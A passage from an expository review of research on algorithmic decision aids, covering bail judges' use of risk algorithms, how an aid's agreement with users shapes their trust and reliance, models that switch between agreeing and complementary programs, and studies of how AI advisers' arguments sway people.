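Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the program would have done alone. In the control cases, the comparison with the judge is uncertain only for the 9.4 percent in which the program recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded bail. Either the program or the judge was wrong in each of these cases, but the records don't show which. If both kinds of error count equally, the difference between their error rates could lie anywhere in a range 18.8 points wide. D'Amour explains that combining the two halves of the trial narrows the range, because the judge granted bonds to somewhat different people in each. The narrower range was enough to establish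 that the program alone would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did.

### Judges who override an algorithm

In many courts, judges see a recommendation in every case, so researchers can study only what happens when judges reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) does this for bail decisions in an American city. It too lacks outcomes for people the judges detained. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the paper's solution as one of a group of methods that use differences between judges. If cases reach judges more or less at random, a lenient judge's records show how some of the people a strict judge detains would have behaved if released.

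Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 140 of them misbehave, while a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 similar defendants and 220 misbehave. The 200 additional releases brought 80 additional cases of misconduct, a rate of 40 percent. This assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. Estimating the rate for the 100 defendants whom neither judge releases still requires some extrapolation.

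Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

Records of judges' overrides are strong evidence about who should be allowed to overrule an algorithm. They aren't evidence about how the advice influenced judges, because they include no decisions made without it. When a judge follows the advice, the records don't show whether she changed her mind or agreed from the start. A judge whose overrides are no better than chance might still decide much better with the algorithm than she would have without it.

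The findings also seem to conflict with the Wisconsin trial, in which the program alone did worse than the judge. The programs, the courts and the definitions of a mistake all differ, so neither result is strong evidence about algorithms in general.

### When the advice changes the cost of a decision

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used an unplanned control group. Bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others, so she could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk information. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

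The 35 percent is a relative rise, so the take-up rate also depends on how often judges would have been lenient without the advice. If they would have been lenient in half of those cases, the rise takes them to 67.5 percent, and the take-up rate is 17.5 / 50, or 35 percent. If they would have been lenient in only a fifth, the rise takes them to 27 percent, and the take-up rate is 7 / 80, or about 9 percent.

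Albright's explanation also makes it harder to define an unaided decision. Her results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases a defendant despite the risk has to answer for it if things go wrong, but presumably has less to answer for if an official program recommended the release. The judge might then decide differently without having changed her opinion of the defendant. An experiment that asks volunteers for an initial decision and then shows them advice misses this effect, because nobody will blame them for the result.

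*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have had "at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions," and that researchers know little about how responses to advice vary across judges and courts.

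## How disagreement affects trust in later advice

The complementary aid in the 2022 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed more decisions than the human-like one, but the session lasted only about 21 minutes, and a hospital might use an aid for years. If every contradiction makes people a little less willing to listen next time, the aid that contradicts them most could end up with the least influence.

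The complementary aid could lose some trust and still keep its lead over the human-like aid. On the figures from that experiment, its take-up rate could fall by more than a quarter before it lost its lead in overall influence, and by nearly a third, for good and bad advice alike, before it lost its lead in accuracy gain. This assumes that people trust the human-like aid as much as before.

### Judging an aid by how often it agrees

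Someone who never learns how their decisions turned out has to judge an aid in some other way. A college, for example, doesn't find out how the applicants it rejected would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, suspected that people in this position treat their own confident answers as correct and judge the aid by whether it agrees with those answers.

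In Lu and Yin's first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. The first 20 were cases where people in a pilot study had felt confident and at least 80 percent had given the same answer. Lu and Yin wrote the advice themselves so that it matched the majority's answer in 40, 70 or 100 percent of these cases, depending on the group. In every group, the advice was right in 14 of the 20 cases. The majority was also right in 14, so the advice that always agreed repeated all six of the majority's mistakes. The advice that agreed least corrected all six but was wrong in six other cases. Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't tell the corrections from the mistakes.

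Everyone then received identical advice on ten cases that people in the pilot had felt unsure about. This avoids the problem with the 2022 take-up rates, where each aid contradicted people on different cases. Participants whose aid had always agreed with them took opposing advice significantly more often than those whose aid had agreed least (p = 0.004), a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also rated their aid as more accurate and more reliable. But take-up rose with agreement for wrong advice as well as correct advice, so agreement had not made participants any better at choosing which advice to take.

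In a second experiment, 466 new participants also learned, after the 20 confident cases, that the aid had been right in either 50 or 80 percent of them. They then relied on it mostly according to its accuracy, and how often it had agreed with them no longer mattered much. In a third experiment, disagreement on confident cases lowered reliance if the aid had also agreed with participants mostly on confident cases, but made no difference if it had agreed mostly on unsure ones.

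The second result matters for the 2022 experiment because its participants learned the correct answer after each of the first 25 cases, which gave them a better way to judge the aid than whether it agreed with them. If they judged it that way, the complementary aid's low take-up rate is due less to lost trust and more to the cases on which it contradicted them.

In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the earlier disagreements are on cases where people are unsure. Their 493 participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The researchers had trained two equally accurate models (66 percent) that gave different answers on some cases. In ten difficult cases, they chose which model's answer to show so that the advice matched the participant's own answer nine times, five times or once. For the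 next 15 cases, everyone got advice from the same model.

Earlier agreement barely affected how often participants' final decisions matched the advice. The rate was 9 percentage points higher after moderate agreement than after low agreement, but only among people who received no feedback on outcomes, and the evidence for this difference was weak (one-sided p < 0.07). High agreement did not raise the rate further. Agreement did make participants without feedback more confident in their own predictions. Some of that confidence was probably unjustified, since agreement from an aid that relies on the same evidence as the person is little extra reason to think the person is right.

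The two studies are consistent if contradicting people reduces their trust only where they feel sure of themselves. But the studies also differ in other ways. Fogliato and colleagues told participants that the models were well calibrated and showed them the predicted probabilities, which gave them other reasons to trust the models. They also had only about 27 participants in each of their 18 conditions, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

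### Turning the effect into a formula

The model by Amin and colleagues puts a number on this dependence. The chance that an unsure user follows the aid equals its rate of agreement with them on the cases where they feel confident and keep their own answer. If *c* is the share of confident cases in which the aid contradicts them,

chance of following the aid when unsure = 1 − c

error when unsure = (1 − c) × aid's error + c × user's error

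Suppose that when users feel unsure, they are wrong 40 percent of the time on their own and the aid is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the aid contradicts them in 20 percent of the cases where they feel confident, they follow it in 80 percent of the unsure cases, and their error rate in those cases is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 percent. If it contradicts them in 60 percent of the confident cases, they follow it in only 40 percent of the unsure cases, and their error rate there rises to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 percent, even though the aid's advice on those cases is just as good.

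The model can also produce the opposite of the 2022 experiment's result. Suppose a user feels confident in 50 of 100 cases and unsure in the other 50, and the aid's errors in the unsure cases are unrelated to the user's. The user and the aid then disagree in 21 of the unsure cases.

| | Aid that contradicts 20% of confident answers | Aid that contradicts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing advice, confident cases | 10 | 30 |
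| Opposing advice, unsure cases | 21 | 21 |
| Chance of following it when unsure | 80% | 40% |
| Decisions changed | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| Take-up rate, all opposing advice | 54% | 16% |

The second aid contradicts the user more often and changes half as many decisions. This follows largely from the assumption that confident users never change their minds. Contradicting a confident user then can't improve the decision, even if the aid is right, and it lowers trust. A user who is right in 90 percent of confident cases would trust a flawless aid less than one that copied their mistakes, because the flawless aid would contradict them in the other 10 percent.

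Lu and Yin's first experiment allows a rough check of the formula. Participants' initial answers matched the least agreeing aid in 45 percent of the confident cases and the most agreeing one in 90 percent, so the formula predicts a gap in later take-up of about 46 percentage points. The observed gap was half a standard deviation, which is at most about 25 points because a rate between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5. The model gets the direction right but predicts an effect of agreement on trust about twice as large as the observed one, or larger. It also omits what users know about the aid's accuracy, which largely replaced agreement as an influence on trust in the second experiment.

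Modest changes to the assumptions reverse the order of the two aids in the table. If contradictions reduce trust half as much, and users give way in a quarter of confident disagreements, the first aid changes about 21 decisions and the second about 22.

### Switching between two models

A designer who accepts the model wants an aid that agrees with users when they feel sure and is accurate when they don't. Amin and colleagues prove that a single program faces a trade-off between these goals. They define a price, which is how much the program's loss (a measure of its errors) on unsure cases rises for each unit by which its disagreement on confident cases falls. For a standard kind of statistical model, they show that

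price ≥ λ / (2α − 1) × (D_c / D_a) × (−cos φ)

Here α is the user's accuracy in confident cases, and λ is a constant that depends on the shape of the two loss functions. D_c and D_a measure how far the program's settings are from those of the best complementary program and the best agreeing program, respectively. The angle φ measures how strongly the two goals conflict. If it is 90 degrees or less, progress toward one goal doesn't harm the other, and the formula sets no minimum loss from pursuing both.

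As the program approaches perfect agreement, D_a falls toward zero and the price rises without limit. The price also rises when users are more often wrong when they feel confident. The term 2α − 1 is 0.8 for users who are right in 90 percent of confident cases and 0.2 for those who are right in 60 percent, so the minimum price is four times as high for the second group.

The proof is a better argument against perfect agreement than against compromise. A small step away from the best setting for one goal hardly harms that goal, so a designer could make the best complementary aid slightly more agreeable with very little loss of complementarity.

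To remedy this, Amin and colleagues train two programs. One learns the correct answers, with most weight on cases where users tend to be unsure. The other learns to predict the users' own answers, including their mistakes, with most weight on cases where they tend to be sure. Ideally the system would choose between them based on the user's confidence, but it usually can't measure that, so it shows the advice of whichever program is more confident in its own answer.

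The test used photographs of everyday objects, which people recognize easily, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. People working alone were right 65.1 percent of the time.

| Aid | Aid alone | Simulated user with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing program | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary program | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single program trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
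| Switching by the user's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Switching by the programs' confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

In simulation, switching raised accuracy by 6.0 percentage points over the ordinary program and by 4.2 points over the best single program. (The paper reports these as relative gains of 9 and 6 percent.) No one received advice from any of these systems. The researchers estimated people's accuracy and confidence from 4,644 judgments of 500 images, used another program to extend the confidence estimates to the other images, and then simulated each final decision with their own model of trust. The test shows that switching works if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether they do.

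Even within the simulation, the gain may have come from better advice rather than better-managed trust. The switching system alone is right 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for the ordinary program, and the simulated users would have done better still by following its advice every time. To isolate the effect of agreement, the researchers would need to compare the switching system with an equally accurate program that ignores users' confidence.

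### What people say and what they do

Most of the evidence that contradiction damages trust comes from ratings, which can change without a matching change in decisions, as they did in the 2022 experiment.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separately measured what people thought of an AI adviser, how much they felt it had influenced them, and how much their decisions changed. They asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the companies with an AI that argued for its own ranking, and ranked them again. The researchers rotated the AI's ranking through all six possible orders, regardless of what the participant had chosen, so the amount of disagreement was largely due to chance.

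For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age or income. This raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 percent. The average movement toward the AI's ranking was about 56 percent of the average initial distance with the personal arguments, compared with about 37 percent without them. Participants who received the personal arguments also reported feeling more influenced, at 5.2 compared with 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Yet their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, its intelligence and the soundness of its advice did not detectably change, so these ratings did not reflect the effect of the personal arguments.

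The further a participant's ranking was from the AI's at the start, the less sound they judged its advice (a correlation of −0.23) and the less their confidence grew. Participants who started further away also moved further toward the AI's ranking (a correlation of 0.40), partly because someone who already agrees with the AI can't move closer. As a share of the available distance, movement was about the same however far apart they had started. In terms of a yes/no decision, disagreement lowered people's opinion of the advice but didn't make them less likely to take it.

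The experiment can't show whether a lower opinion of an adviser's advice affects later decisions, because each participant made one set of decisions with one adviser. There was also no correct ranking, so the study couldn't measure accuracy.

People may even prefer an adviser who disagrees with them, at least when it shares their values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the choice is between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who puts friendship above achievement, the advisers reply as follows:

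- One recommends the party, because being there shows care for the friend. It matches both the decision and the reasons that the person's values favor.
- Another recommends the party because it strengthens the person's reputation. It matches only the decision.
- The last recommends staying home, because a friendship lasts longer if the person doesn't overextend themselves. It matches only the reasons.

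When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar dilemma, participants chose the one that matched their reasons but not their decision 40 percent of the time, the one that matched both 31 percent, and the one that matched only their decision 29 percent. This preference faded when they picked an adviser for new tasks without seeing its replies. In that case, they chose to have no adviser 12 percent of the time if they would only consult it, 27 percent if it would draft a message, and 38 percent if it would act for them.

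This is weaker evidence for disagreement than it looks. Participants never said what they would do in a dilemma, so an adviser that opposed the option their measured values favored may have agreed with their actual opinion. Park and colleagues also left out an adviser that matched neither the decision nor the reasons, so the results can't show whether people like disagreement in general or only when it rests on reasons they share. Participants made no decisions after reading the advice, so the study measured which adviser they liked but not whether they would follow its advice.

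### Should an aid agree more or less?

The best argument for an aid that agrees with people more often is that it can only help them if they keep listening to it. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, when people didn't know how accurate the aid was, its agreement on cases they were confident about made them more willing to take its advice on cases where they needed help. Participants in that experiment and the 2022 one saw the advice in every case, whereas a doctor who finds a program irritating can stop opening it. The complementary aid's low ratings suggest that people might stop using it, even though it came with a larger gain in accuracy.

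People who trust an aid because it agrees with them also trust its wrong advice. An aid that copies users' confident answers confirms their confident mistakes, which they are least likely to catch themselves. In Amin and colleagues' simulation, users were less accurate with the agreeing program than alone.

The argument for an aid that disagrees more starts from the fact that advice confirming a person's answer to a yes/no question almost never corrects a mistake. The most direct evidence is the 2022 experiment, in which the aid that contradicted people most corrected the most mistakes and probably improved accuracy the most. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that a designer can limit the loss of trust, without losing any corrections, by telling users how accurate the aid has been.

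Reporting an aid's accuracy can preserve trust after disagreement only if the accuracy is known and high. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants relied on the advice less when they received outcome feedback. When earlier agreement with the aid was low, their final decisions matched its advice 66 percent of the time with feedback and 76 percent without. A radiology department that gets biopsy results within days can show its doctors where the program was right and they were wrong. A college admissions office can't do this, so its staff are more likely to stop trusting an aid that often contradicts them.

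Researchers could test whether a complementary aid keeps its larger influence by assigning people to different aids for several months and letting them ignore the advice or switch it off. At intervals, everyone would decide the same few test cases with identical advice, as in the second half of Lu and Yin's experiment. Any drop in how often people followed the advice on those cases would show how much trust each aid had lost, and the ordinary cases in between would show whether the complementary aid still changed more decisions.
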